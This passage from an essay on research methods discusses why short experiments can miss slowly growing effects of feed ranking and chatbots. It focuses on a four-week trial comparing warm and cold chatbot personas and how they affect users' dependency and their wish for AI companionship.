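A short experiment can miss an effect that builds up slowly. In the toy law of the first section, constant promotion added 0.05 a week to Mara's gap between crime and comedy. For someone who starts out indifferent, one week of promotion raises the crime share on a common menu from 50% to 51.2%. With one pick per person and the usual 80% chance of detection, a study would need about 25,000 people per group to find that difference, so a one-week study with a thousand people would almost certainly miss it. After 20 weeks, the share is 73%, and about 70 people per group are enough.

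The same objection applies to positive results. An effect found after a week may still grow, or it may already be as large as it will get. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth one day after the intervention, and the X study surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, so neither shows how the effect develops afterwards.

In experiments on social networks, people whose feeds were changed may influence people in the control group. If users who became two degrees warmer pass on a quarter of the change to friends in the control group, the measured difference falls to 1.5 degrees. More importantly, when only a thousand readers have a new feed, the people who write posts carry on as before. If a platform changed the ranking for everybody, activists and newspapers would find that different posts did well and would adjust what they wrote. The overall effect could then be larger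 or smaller than the experiment suggests, even if the experiment perfectly measured the effect of changing one user's feed while everyone else's stayed the same. This limits what we can infer from the Meta null results about a world without feed algorithms, and it limits what we can infer from the positive results on X just as much.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

There is direct evidence that repetition matters for conversational systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model, from cold and formal to warm and personal, by adding a chosen amount of a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations. This is harder for users to override than a written instruction. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to a randomly assigned version for five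 to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a final survey a month later.

The researchers distinguish liking something from wanting more of it. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and got used to the cold ones. Yet over the same weeks, users of the warm versions reported more sadness than users of the cold ones when conversations ended, and this difference grew. At the end of the month, their intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher than in the cold group (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5). A month after a single conversation, the difference was 1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

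Whether this counts as a stronger preference depends on the definition. The warm versions strengthened preference in the sense of which option someone would favour, but their advantage in how much people enjoyed them was shrinking. A log of conversations would mainly record which option people favoured.

Because participants were randomly assigned to versions, independent change doesn't explain the differences between the versions. Learning is harder to exclude. Participants' enjoyment declined, which fits badly with the idea that people new to AI companions discovered they like having one and so wanted to continue. But they could still have learned something else, such as that a chatbot can serve as company at all.

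The evidence for wanting also comes mostly from what people said. Kirk and colleagues included one test of behavior, in which participants could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Goodbyes were most common for the moderately warm version, but the average rates for the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

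The month-long trial measured intentions as it ended, so it doesn't show whether they lasted after a month without the chatbot. Only the people who had a single conversation were measured after a month's gap, and they had the least exposure to the chatbot. Comparing the two trials is also less reliable than comparing versions within one, because people weren't randomly assigned between the two trials.

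Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by the direction in which their ratings changed over the month. They classified 23% as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. With the published odds ratio of 1.28, that corresponds to about 25% of people in the warm group and 21% in the cold group. So most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot could also have shown it with a cold one, and noise in the ratings would put some people in this category whichever version they used. For any one person who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot, the chance that the warmth was responsible could be anywhere from about one in six to 100%.
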